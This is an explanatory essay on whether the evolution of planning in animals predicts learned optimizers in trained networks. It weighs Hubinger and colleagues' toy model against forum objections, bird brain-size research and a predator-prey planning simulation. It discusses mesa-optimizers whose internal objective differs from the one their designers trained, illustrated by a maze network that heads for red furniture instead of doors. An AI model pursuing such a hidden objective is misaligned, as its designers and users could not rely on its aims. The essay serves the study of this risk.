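# Whether the evolution of flexible planning predicts learned optimizers in trained networks

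## Learned optimizers and the comparison with evolution

A learned optimizer is a trained model that, when it runs, searches through possible answers or plans for one that scores well by a standard inside the model. In principle, this search can develop during training, as other skills do, without programmers building it in. AI safety researchers worry about this because the standard inside the model could differ from the one its designers trained it on.

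Many discussions of learned optimizers compare training with evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, but by keeping whatever helped organisms leave descendants, it eventually produced some that can learn and plan. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also keeps what works without foresight. The argument is that if a network has to handle enough different tasks, gradient descent may well produce a planner inside it, as natural selection did in animals that had to cope with a changeable world. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, gives the famous example of humans, whom evolution "optimized" for leaving more offspring but who act for pleasure, love and curiosity.

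The inference from evolution to learned optimizers assumes that biologists are right about why flexible planners evolved and that training resembles evolution in the respects that produced them. Either assumption could be wrong.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a process the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses for selection the base objective. If a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs, gradient descent is the base optimizer and a measure of sorting errors is the base objective. By analogy, natural selection is also a base optimizer,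 and its base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

A mesa-optimizer is a model that is itself an optimizer and was produced by another optimizer, called the base optimizer. ("Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one above.) An optimizer, in the strict sense used here, searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. An ordinary cat-and-dog classifier also does no searching, so it is not an optimizer either.

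The mesa-objective is the criterion that guides a mesa-optimizer's search. Suppose a network learns to reach the door in mazes, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. A network that searches for routes to red things would do perfectly in training, but in a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would navigate competently to the furniture.

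Planning means predicting the outcomes of possible actions and using those predictions to choose one, while acting from habit means repeating what worked before. For example, someone who hears that a bridge is closed might plan another way home before setting off, or might turn towards the bridge out of habit because that turn has always led home.

Meta-learning is training across many tasks so that a system learns how to adapt within each one. For example, a network with memory might play thousands of short games, each with two slot machines whose odds are new. Gradient descent adjusts the weights across games, which is the outer loop. A network that does well will have learned a way of playing, such as trying both machines and then staying with the one that pays more, and this adaptation within a game is the inner loop. Each game is an episode, a bounded run after which the situation resets.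 In-context learning is this sort of adaptation to examples in a model's input. A language model given three words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, and then a fourth word may reverse the fourth, though its weights have not changed.

### Adapting, planning and searching by an objective

People who draw on evolution in this debate can easily confuse three claims: that a system adapts within its lifetime, that it plans, and that it searches according to its own objective. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

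The slot-machine network's play improves during a game while its weights stay fixed, so it is a within-lifetime learner. But a running tally of payouts and a rule like "stay with the higher tally" would be enough for that, and this requires no looking ahead or comparing plans.

A traditional chess program plans by looking several moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions and picking a move. It may learn nothing from one game to the next, and its programmers wrote its scoring rule, so its objective did not come from training.

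Searching by an internal objective need not involve planning either. A network could fit a line through a set of points in its input by reducing an error step by step. That is a search by an internal objective, but the network predicts no consequences of any action. The maze network with a route-finder inside it and "something red" as its target would both plan and search by an objective that training happened to give it.

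Researchers can test for adaptation by freezing the weights and checking whether performance still improves over an episode. They can test for planning by changing the layout, or the value of an outcome, and checking whether behaviour changes at once, before any new trial and error. The claim about objectives is much harder to establish. Researchers can put the system in a situation where two candidate objectives would lead to different behaviour, as with the blue doors and the red furniture, but a network that heads for the furniture might simply react to red things without any search. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internal computation.

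### Why varied tasks might favour search

Some tasks need no search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a base optimizer gains nothing from producing a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes useful as the number of situations a system must handle grows.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits. Choosing one option out of two takes one bit, and choosing one out of 1,024 takes ten, because it means halving the set ten times. The paper suggests that guaranteeing some level of performance in an environment requires a minimum amount of this narrowing down. It can happen during training, when the base optimizer tunes the model's reactions, or at run time, when the model searches for a good action. At run time the model only has to deal with the situation it is in, while the base optimizer has to prepare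 reactions for every situation that might come up.

Their toy model puts this into a formula:

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, in the environment. The model assumes that each one needs a completely distinct policy, that is, its own way of behaving.
- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
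- x is the number of bits of optimization that the trained model does for itself in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits that the base optimizer must spend to produce a model capable of x.
- x* is the best choice of x. "Argmax" means the value of x at which the expression in brackets is largest.

Producing the search ability uses f(x), and the remaining P − f(x), which cannot be negative, goes into tuning reactions. This remainder is divided evenly among the N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The search adds its full x bits in every instance.

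The paper gives no numbers and no particular f. With f(x) = x² and P = 100, chosen for illustration, the expression becomes (100 − x²)/N + x. Its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero at x* = N/2, which is 1 for two instances and 5 for ten. Each extra bit of search adds a full bit in every instance, whereas a bit of training adds only 1/N of a bit to each. Adding search therefore helps until the next bit would use up N bits of training. When N is 20 or more, all of P goes into search.

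With this f, a little search helps even when there is only one instance, because the first small amount of search takes almost no bits. That is unrealistic for machinery that has to exist before it does anything useful. Adding a fixed start-up requirement of K = 10 bits, also for illustration, means that any search takes 10 + x² bits, while no search takes none. The best searcher then achieves 90/N + N/4 bits per instance, and a model without search achieves 100/N. The searcher does better when N/4 > 10/N, or N² > 40, which means N above about 6.3.

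| Instances (N) | Best x, no start-up cost | Total bits per instance | Best x, start-up cost of 10 | Total bits per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 18.2 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 3.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 11.5 |

With the start-up cost included, the best amount of search jumps from zero to 3.5 bits as the number of instances rises from six to seven. The size of the training budget doesn't affect where the jump falls, as long as the budget covers the start-up cost. Experiments that train networks on few tasks and on many could test whether real networks change abruptly at some level of task diversity.

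### What the model takes for granted

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, challenged several of them.

The model assumes that f does not depend on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever one applies it. A reader objected that a useful optimizer has to contain knowledge of its domain, or else it repeats work that training has already done. Many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have structure the solver can exploit. A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that f varies with the environment, but held that the model only needs f to vary much less than the amount of search a task calls for. This matters because if f grew in proportion to the number of instances, say f(x) =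 Nx²/2, then N would cancel out and x* would stay at 1 however varied the environment became, until the budget ran out. Diversity therefore favours search only if skill at searching carries over from one situation to the next.

Another commenter pointed to GPT-2, an early language model, which does well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. When tasks share a policy, the base optimizer does not have to split its optimization among them, and adding tasks makes training more worthwhile. The effective N may then be far smaller than the number of tasks. As the paper notes in a footnote, N is also somewhat vague. It is unclear whether N is larger for an environment that keeps the same broad features and randomizes the details, or for one with two families of situations that differ from each other but vary little within themselves. Counting how many "different" habitats an animal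 faces raises the same problem.

Search also needs good information, because it generalizes only if the system can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi with a built-in tree search, has the exact rules of the game. This approach did not carry over to the systems that played the video games Dota and StarCraft, which, as far as outsiders could tell, relied on trained reactions.

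The same discussion produced an example of a task where reactions fail. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn the string is replaced by its output from a scrambling function (SHA-256, which cryptographers use because its output looks random). After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. There is no pattern to learn, so a player can only play well by trying out the continuations or memorizing them all. Most real tasks, however, are full of patterns. One participant maintained that, given enough capacity and training, trained reactions can reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, but nobody could define "realistic" precisely enough to settle the question.

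### Simplicity, speed, reachability and memory

The task is only part of the 2019 argument. The rest concerns the base optimizer and the sort of model it works on.

A description-length penalty discourages systems that take a lot of information to specify, and Hubinger and colleagues expect it to favour mesa-optimizers. In their example of a single long maze, a list of every turn would be lengthy, while a general procedure for solving mazes is short and yields the same path. Training that favours compact models might therefore produce a general maze solver from just one maze. Chess is a larger example, since one strategy (looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb) covers an enormous number of positions.

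A time penalty, which penalizes systems for computing longer when they run, should have the opposite effect, because it favors preparing answers during training over working them out at run time. The paper also conjectures, in what it labels speculation, that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

Training may also be unable to reach a search procedure. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to help or at least not do much harm, and half of a search procedure may be useless. If so, training could never find search even when N is far above the threshold at which search becomes the better solution. The start-up overhead K in the example above doesn't include this difficulty. According to the paper, training can find search more easily in larger and more flexible models. Memory also helps, because a recurrent network, which passes information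 from each step to the next, can store partial results and so search for longer. Programmers can reduce the pressure to learn search by building a search in by hand, because the model then has less use for one of its own.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a forum post, disputes the claim about compactness. Description length doesn't measure how much computation a program uses. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful. A modern network's computation is fixed before training, and training adjusts the weights to get the best result from it. A search uses part of that computation on candidates it will discard, whereas a direct rule might use all of it. The post makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as random mazes. It also accepts that evolution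 favoured compactness, because a small genome has to specify a large brain, whereas gradient descent sets the weights directly.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom the post quotes, answered that this objection treats search as trying options one at a time. By search he meant general problem-solving, which breaks problems into subproblems, uses shortcuts that work across many problems, and takes far less computation. Neither side had measurements. Still, search can be simple to describe but take a lot of computation to run, so evidence that training favours simple models is not yet evidence that it favours models that search.

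Later writing is sometimes less careful than the 2019 paper. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing systems of many AI agents, restates compression, diversity and complex tasks as "three converging pressures" that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. The 2019 paper offered these as hypotheses and said that researchers understood the conditions for mesa-optimization very poorly.

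### How far the comparison with evolution was meant to go

Hubinger and colleagues first use evolution to explain their terms. Natural selection is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a person who decides not to have children acts on a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. They later use evolution to illustrate their toy model. Natural selection has to divide its optimization across a very wide range of circumstances, so anything it tunes directly, as in plants, stays simple. Animals with nervous systems can do their own optimizing based on what they find around them, and humans do this well enough to thrive in places their ancestors never saw.

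A footnote to the first passage reads, "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny", and describes the comparison as evocative and, "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof shows that a blind process of selection can produce planners at least once, but not how often this happens or whether a different blind process will do it too. Plants live in the same varied world as animals and have done very well without planning, so a varied world cannot be enough by itself to produce planners. Something else must determine which lineages evolve planning, and the comparison with training is useful only to the extent that we can identify it.

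### Should search define the concept?

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger defended defining optimizers by their internal workings. His example is a network that learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. If the arrow is moved to the middle of a larger maze, the network may go to the end or to the arrow, and researchers could not have told which from its behaviour in training. For the same reason, they cannot tell from behaviour in training whether a model searches or follows a stock of rules that gives the same results. The answer depends on which kind of internal mechanism training tends to produce, and judging how simple an optimizer is, or how easily gradient descent finds one, requires a description of what happens inside it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on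 behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points and thought they made the problem worse.

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the forum posts, Abram Demski objects that the 2019 definition leaves out too much. He distinguishes selection, where a process can try many options and keep the best, from control, where a system gets a single run and must steer as it goes. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are controllers. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, in that it achieves difficult things in difficult surroundings with no target written down inside it. A chess program is a controller that uses selection internally to choose its moves. The 2019 definition covers the chess program but excludes the others, and Demski doubts that powerful systems become "agent-like" only once they use selection internally. The 2019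 paper partly concedes this in a footnote, which says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, objects to picturing a learned optimizer as a tidy search module. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to look ahead and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of looking ahead. On this view, current networks already do a little of what worries people, in a messy and distributed form, and will gradually do more of it. Whether a network does search would then be a poor yes-or-no question.

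The dispute also affects the comparison with evolution. One commenter on the forum version remarked that humans learn well without doing "search", depending on how loosely one uses the word, and that they do not seem to have one objective either. Someone may set out to raise a family and later decide on a life of public service. On a strict reading, then, humans may not be mesa-optimizers, in which case they do not prove that mesa-optimizers can exist. On a loose reading such as Wentworth's, humans qualify, but the claim that training will produce searchers then comes close to the claim that it will produce capable problem-solvers, and the link to a single hidden objective gets weaker. An argument that uses the loose reading for humans and the strict one for networks is not valid. Asking separately about adaptation, planning and objectives avoids most of this problem, since the first two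 can be tested whatever one thinks of the third.

### The proposed matches

The comparison depends on pairing features of evolution with features of training. Task diversity in training corresponds to ecological uncertainty in evolution, meaning how much the conditions an individual may be born into vary. Each pairing is a testable hypothesis.

| In evolution | In training | What would support the match | What would undercut it |
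|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable habitat | Task diversity | Animals from less predictable habitats adapt or plan more, and networks do so as their tasks multiply | Animals cope through hardy bodies or simple rules, or one shared policy serves all of a network's tasks |
| Lifetime | Episode | In both, learning emerges only where enough time remains to use what the learner finds out | The result depends on whether one compares a lifetime to an episode or to a whole training run |
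| Brain cost | Compute penalty | In both, raising the cost of computation reduces planning | Brains cost energy to grow and maintain, while a network of fixed size costs the same to run whatever it computes |
| Genome | Weights | Both store what the base optimizer has found, and tighter limits on storage favour general learning | The genome specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets every weight |

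## Brain size in birds from variable habitats

If ecological uncertainty corresponds to task diversity, animals from variable habitats should be more flexible than those from stable ones. Birds are a good group for testing this because they live on almost all of the world's land, experience very different amounts of seasonal change, and include some species with very large brains for their bodies.

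According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they let animals respond to new or changing conditions with learned or invented behaviour. A bird that can't reach its usual food under snow might remember where it hid seeds in autumn, or find a way into a rubbish bin. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so large brains should be most common where this flexibility most improves survival. Biologists usually measure brain size relative to body size, since an ostrich has a larger brain than a crow mainly because it is a much larger bird.

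The hypothesis is that large brains help animals survive in changeable places and that such places caused large brains to evolve. Only the second claim resembles the argument that varied training tasks produce search.

### The association across species

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the brain size of 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species by filling each skull with lead shot and measuring the shot's volume. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how green the vegetation was across each species' range, as a stand-in for food supply, and how much that greenness varied within and between years. For birds that stay in one region all year, they also estimated how long snow covered the ground.

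Among 835 resident species, those from more variable regions had larger brains for their size. Brains were also larger in low-latitude regions where the food supply changes from year to year, for instance through occasional droughts, so cold winters do not fully explain the pattern. The association remained after accounting for diet, habitat, development time and social behaviour, although complete data on all these factors were available for only 242 species.

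The association was weak, however. Environmental variation accounted for only about 4% of the differences in brain size that remained after removing the effect of body size. The share was 19% in woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% in owls, but those figures come from just 31 and 21 species. In the Galliformes, the order that includes grouse, pheasants and turkeys, brain size did not increase with variability.

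Migratory birds showed no association either. They leave before the food runs out, so they face much less variation than occurs at their breeding grounds over the year. Their brains were also smaller than those of residents, and smaller still in species that travel further, perhaps because long flights leave less energy for brain tissue.

### Controlling for shared ancestry

Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a large-brained owl moved north millions of years ago and its descendants split into twenty large-brained northern species. Counting each species separately would give twenty cases of northern life going with large brains, though the two may have come together only once.

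Sayol and colleagues therefore used phylogenetic generalized least squares, a regression that accounts for the species' family tree. The more ancestry two species share, the less their resemblance counts as evidence for the hypothesis, because the regression attributes more of it to descent. The method also estimates λ (lambda), which is 0 if relatedness makes no difference and 1 if relatives resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had changed at random along the branches of the tree. In the brain-size models, λ was about 0.9, so the correction mattered a great deal. The results were much the same with 100 alternative family trees.

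This correction prevents double counting, but it can't show whether the habitat or the brain came first, and it can't rule out an unmeasured third factor.

### Which came first

To investigate whether larger brains evolved before or after birds moved into seasonal regions, Sayol and colleagues reconstructed when lineages had moved between tropical and temperate regions and when they had started or stopped migrating. They then compared Brownian-motion models, in which brain size drifts with no preferred value, with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck models, in which selection pulls it towards an optimum that can differ between ways of life. The best-fitting model had different optima, with larger brains for residents of temperate regions than for tropical birds. This is consistent with brains having grown after birds moved into seasonal regions, but the researchers acknowledge that the ancestors may already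 have had large brains when they arrived.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, found that birds often had large brains before they moved into variable habitats, and that large brains made the move easier. Large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, according to *Which came first*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of the research. The study did find evidence that large brains are useful. Among 126 North American land birds, tracked with annual counts that began in 1966, larger-brained species had steadier populations from year to year.

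Sayol and colleagues had already argued that this order of events would still fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Brains use a lot of energy, so a lineage that brought a large one into a seasonal region would probably lose it over time unless it was useful there. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives variable habitats the smaller role of keeping out small-brained lineages and preserving large brains that had evolved for other reasons. In the argument about training, varied tasks would have to create the ability to search, because a network typically starts with random weights and no such ability.

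### How grouse manage without large brains

Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and least predictable places on Earth, yet they have some of the smallest brains of any birds for their size. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) asked whether such birds are random exceptions to the general trend toward larger brains in variable habitats.

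They divided the world into six kinds of environment, from warm and steady to cold and unpredictable, and compared the relative brain sizes of 1,280 resident species. For each environment, they also drew 10,000 random sets of species from the whole sample to see what chance would produce. In most environments, brain sizes clustered around a single middle value. In the coldest and least predictable, both large and small brains were more common than expected by chance, and medium-sized ones were almost absent. The 623 migratory species showed no such split, which suggests that winter causes it.

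Large-brained residents get through the winter by hiding food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of finding food. Small-brained residents eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but are fibrous, so a bird needs a large gut to digest them. Gut and brain tissue both use a lot of energy, so it is hard to maintain plenty of both. Small-brained residents also have large bodies, which cope better with cold and hold more fat, and they lay many eggs, so their populations can recover after a winter that kills many adults. In *Big brains or big guts* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019), Fristoe points out that large-brained birds can't rely on this kind of recovery because they spend longer raising fewer young.

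The split in brain sizes did not depend on how the researchers corrected for body size. The finding that large-brained birds can't live mainly on leaves and twigs was less robust, since it narrowly missed statistical significance under a different correction (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01). The analysis of egg numbers across the whole sample covered only 272 species.

Fristoe and Botero suggest that medium-sized brains are missing because they would be too small to solve the problems of winter but would use enough energy to rule out a large gut and many eggs. They didn't test this directly. Their explanation resembles Hubinger and colleagues' toy model with a fixed penalty added for any search, in which a little search is worse than none. However, the toy model has a single best amount of search for almost any number of situations, whereas birds in the same climate have two quite different solutions.

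### Brain size and lifespan

If large brains help animals through hard times, species that have them should also live longer. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, compared 384 species and found that they do. Again the effect was small, with relative brain size explaining about 4% of the variation in lifespan. Other researchers have put the figure at 13% in mammals and over 40% in primates.

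The link has several possible explanations. Under the cognitive buffer hypothesis, flexible behaviour prevents deaths. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, large brains take longer to grow, so parents invest more in each chick and the whole life cycle slows down. A long life could also favour a large brain, because a long-lived bird has more time to benefit from what it learns and is more likely to meet a severe winter or drought.

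Minias and Podlaszczuk used the family tree of birds to study whether brain size or lifespan diverged first. After allowing for body size, differences between orders of birds accounted for 56% of the variation in relative brain size but only 25% of the variation in lifespan. The researchers infer that brain sizes diverged early in bird evolution and lifespans later, so large brains are unlikely to be merely a result of long lives. They say they can't rule out reverse causation, and the two traits could have reinforced each other.

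Parrots have long lives and large brains. Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, used zoo records of 133,818 birds to reliably estimate life expectancy for 217 species. Species with larger relative brains lived longer. Slow growth does not seem to explain this, because the effect of brain size hardly changed when the researchers allowed for development time and clutch size. It fell from 0.22 to 0.18 on their standardized scale, and to 0.16 in a smaller analysis that included age at first breeding.

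That result counts against the expensive brain hypothesis in parrots. It is weaker evidence that large brains lengthened lives, because the researchers' causal diagram assumed that any effect ran from brain size to lifespan. They accept that long lives could instead have favoured large brains, although they would then have expected diet to have a strong effect, which they did not find. The inference is also less direct because the data come from zoos, where parrots rarely starve or meet predators, so they can't be living longer because they are clever at avoiding either. Smeele and colleagues' explanation has to be that cleverness reduced deaths in the wild over many generations, and that parrots then evolved to age more slowly.

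### What brain size can and cannot measure

All these studies use relative brain size as a proxy for flexible cognition. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared published brain measurements for over 1,000 species that appear in more than one dataset and found that some estimates differed widely. The brain sizes of 159 other species fell between the lowest and highest estimates for one parakeet. One dataset listed a fairywren's body mass as 0.98 grams instead of about 9.8.

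They then analysed 59 species of crows and related birds in several ways, all of them defensible. Environmental variation had no association with brain size when they measured it using temperature, but it did when they used Sayol's measures, which were available for 46 of the species. This association was no longer statistically significant after they reclassified species in which only some populations migrate as residents.

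The reclassification moved the main p-value from 0.03 to 0.055, across the conventional threshold of 0.05, but hardly changed the estimated effects, so it does less damage than the loss of significance suggests. Hooper and colleagues make the same point and add that a larger sample might be more stable. Sayol and colleagues used 835 resident species and took brain and body measurements from the same specimens. Minias and Podlaszczuk also cite earlier work that found good agreement between published sources on brain size. The broad association across birds therefore looks more secure than conclusions about any one small group, but Hooper and colleagues note that many studies of brain evolution rely on samples about as small as theirs.

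A more basic objection is that brain size may not indicate ability. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, reports that larger brains have less densely packed neurons.

Neuron counts also provide the best evidence that relative brain size is a useful measure in birds. Researchers from the University of Barcelona and elsewhere counted neurons in more than a hundred bird species. Species with more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain most involved in learning and problem-solving, more often came up with new ways of feeding. Those extra neurons also make the brain larger, both in absolute terms and relative to the body, so a bird's relative brain size is a rough guide to how many pallial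 neurons it has.

The measure of inventiveness also has problems. *Behavioral flexibility* describes how biologists often count published anecdotes about birds using new feeding methods and treat the count as a measure of problem-solving. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that this count rises with relative brain size, whichever correction for body size researchers use. But *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 introduced species, although it used simple correlations that ignore shared ancestry. Ostriches, emus and their relatives are known for small relative brain size, yet *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that birds from this group solved an unfamiliar feeding task.

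Brain size is also a single number, so it can't show differences between kinds of ability. According to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, Clark's nutcrackers, which store a lot of food, do better than other members of the crow family at spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jays do better at tasks modelled on social life. Hooper and colleagues recommend testing cognitive performance directly, within species and between close relatives.

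Even a perfect measure of inventiveness would not measure planning. A gull that drops a shellfish on a road may have predicted that the shell would break, or it may have dropped one by accident and repeated what worked. It would count as an innovator either way, but it planned only if it predicted the result. Fristoe and Botero include planning among the abilities that help large-brained birds through the winter, but they measured brains, bodies, diets and eggs, not planning.

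### Consequences for trained networks

A network can also cope with variety by using a fixed rule. Suppose researchers train one on thousands of different mazes, none of which has loops. A network that always follows the left-hand wall will eventually reach every exit without a map or any comparison of routes. It would handle new mazes of this kind well, and someone who looked only at its success rate might conclude that it had learned to search. A tight time limit would lower that rate, because following the wall is often slow.

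Grouse can treat most winters alike because they always have needles to eat, and migrants avoid winter altogether, so the toy model's N is smaller for both than the climate suggests. An experiment on task diversity should therefore vary how many different responses the tasks require, while ensuring that no single rule does well on all of them.

The two kinds of northern bird also suggest that the starting point matters. Fristoe and Botero think that the ancestors of today's grouse probably already had the traits that now get grouse through the winter when they lived in warm regions, just as the ancestors of crows and owls already had large brains. Selection then kept whichever solution each lineage was closer to. Gradient descent might similarly lead networks with different designs or initial weights to different solutions to the same tasks. If so, one training run that produces a planner,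 or fails to, would be weak evidence of what task diversity does in general.

Network size is no better than brain size as evidence of planning. A network that needs more weights to handle more tasks may be storing more reactions, and a small network may contain a compact search procedure. Only a direct test for planning, such as changing the layout of the environment, could distinguish stored reactions from search. None of these comparisons of brain size across bird species included such a test.

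## Simulated prey that plan or follow habits

Researchers can't tell from brain size whether an animal plans, but in a simulation they can control whether it does and measure how that affects its survival. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated an animal that has to reach safety while a predator hunts it. They ran the same chase with prey that planned and prey that followed habits, and varied how far the prey could see and how cluttered their surroundings were.

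### How the chase works

The world is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prey always starts in the same cell and steps north, south, east or west toward the same safe cell, at least fourteen moves away. The predator starts somewhere different each time. It chases the prey on 75% of its turns and moves at random on the others. Because it often moves two cells at once, it is on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. An episode ends when the prey reaches safety, when the predator catches it, or after 200 steps.

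In the water-like version, the grid is empty and the prey sees only one to five cells ahead. In the land-like version, the prey can see across the whole grid, except where randomly placed obstacles block its view. The obstacles block the predator's view too. Whenever the predator is out of sight, the prey keeps track of the places where it might be.

The planning prey uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Before each move, it picks a likely position for the predator and simulates a sequence of its own moves and the predator's replies. It favours moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations, but also tries some that it has rarely explored. When it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, it continues with random moves to see the outcome, then uses the result to update its estimate of each move along the way. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, makes one real move,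 looks for the predator and starts again. With four choices per step, there are 4,096 (4⁶) possible sequences of six moves, so 5,000 simulated states cover only about six moves ahead.

The habit-following prey has a library of complete paths that got the planner to safety. If it can see the predator at the start, it considers only paths that worked against a predator in that position. It picks a path and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. Paths that succeed, especially quick ones, become more likely to be picked again. Because its paths come from the planner, the habit-follower isn't at a disadvantage merely from having learned less.

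### Where planning paid

In the empty worlds, survival did not differ significantly between planning and habit at any of the five sight ranges. Simulating more states helped the planner more when it could see further, but its successful routes mostly ran along the edges of the grid, and a habit can easily store a route like that. Planning could also do little to improve survival because the predator was faster and the prey had nowhere to hide. In Mugan and MacIver's charts, average survival in empty worlds was at most about 10% for either kind of prey.

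The land-like worlds were 200 random layouts at ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 for an empty grid and 1 for a grid with obstacles in half its cells. The percentages below follow from the formula for entropy.

| Clutter | Entropy | Cells with obstacles | Routes that succeeded | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–0.3 | 0–5% | Few and similar | No significant difference |
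| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Many and varied | Planners survived significantly more often |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | Few and similar | No significant difference |

Survival was highest at middling clutter, though still under half on average even for the best planners.

With few obstacles, the best route hardly depends on what the predator does, and with many, there are only a few ways through. With an intermediate number, the prey can wait behind an obstacle, double back or go round the other side, and which of these works depends on where the predator goes next. Some of the planning prey stepped back and forth behind an obstacle to stay hidden, and some lured the predator away from their route. A stored path fails in these worlds as soon as the predator does something different.

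The prey had to see far for this to happen. When their sight was cut to one, three or five cells in the 30 layouts with the most varied successful routes, planners did no better than habit-followers with full sight, and the hiding disappeared. The planners were still planning, but often from a wrong guess about where the predator was.

Seeing further should also give an animal more time to think, because it notices danger earlier. The simulation tests this only indirectly, because the number of states the prey can simulate per move doesn't depend on how far it sees. If that number stands in for thinking time, the results fit the idea, since simulating more states helped the prey more when it could see further.

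A hybrid version of the prey followed habits in enclosed parts of the grid and planned only when moving into or through well-connected areas, where it was more exposed. In the layouts where planning mattered most, its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned (p = 0.09). A trained network might likewise search only in some situations, so a researcher who tested it only in others could miss the search.

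### What "more variety" has to mean

The results show that varied situations alone do not make planning worthwhile. In an empty grid, running along the edge works about as well as anything else wherever the predator starts, much as the left-hand rule works in any maze without loops. Planning is worthwhile when a situation offers several workable options, the best one depends on facts that emerge only during the episode, and the system has the information and time to compare them.

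Hubinger and colleagues' toy model covers only part of this, because it counts only situations that need distinct policies. It doesn't limit how much a model can search at run time once training has produced that ability. In the grid world, though, a prey animal that sees one cell ahead gains almost nothing from the ability to search. An experiment on task diversity would therefore need to vary how many different responses the tasks require, how early the relevant information arrives, and how much computation the network can do before it must act.

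### From water to land

Mugan and MacIver use their results to explain why land animals seem to plan more than fish. When vertebrates began moving onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see about 100 times further than in water, and vegetation and uneven ground gave them places to hide. Seeing further and having places to hide would together have made planning worthwhile.

To connect the grids with real habitats, the researchers compared how patchy each layout was with published measurements of real landscapes. Planning did significantly better than habit in layouts that resembled land, but not in those that resembled coastal seabeds or dense habitats such as coral reefs. It did best in savanna-like mixtures of open and closed patches. The researchers also point to the Mauthner cell, a nerve cell that triggers very fast escapes in fish and that was lost in vertebrates that evolved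 after amphibians.

Some animals don't fit neatly into this plausible account of why planning would be useful on land. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. The researchers suggest that planning also requires a large brain and the faster neural computation that comes with warm blood. They name cephalopods, such as octopuses, as one of the two invertebrate groups with the best evidence of planning. Cephalopods live in the sea, although they have unusually sharp sight. Even among mammals, planning probably began with slower problems, such as finding a safe route past a predator's den, and only later became useful against moving opponents. If so, the move to land explains at most how planning spread to fast encounters, not how it first arose.

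### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers built the planner by hand and gave it a correct map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. The study measures how much planning helps an animal that already has everything it needs to plan. Nothing in the simulation evolves, so the study does not show that natural selection would produce planning. Selection could get stuck at half-built planners, just as gradient descent might. The best evidence that gradient descent can get past this obstacle is a network that learned to plan while playing the puzzle game Sokoban.

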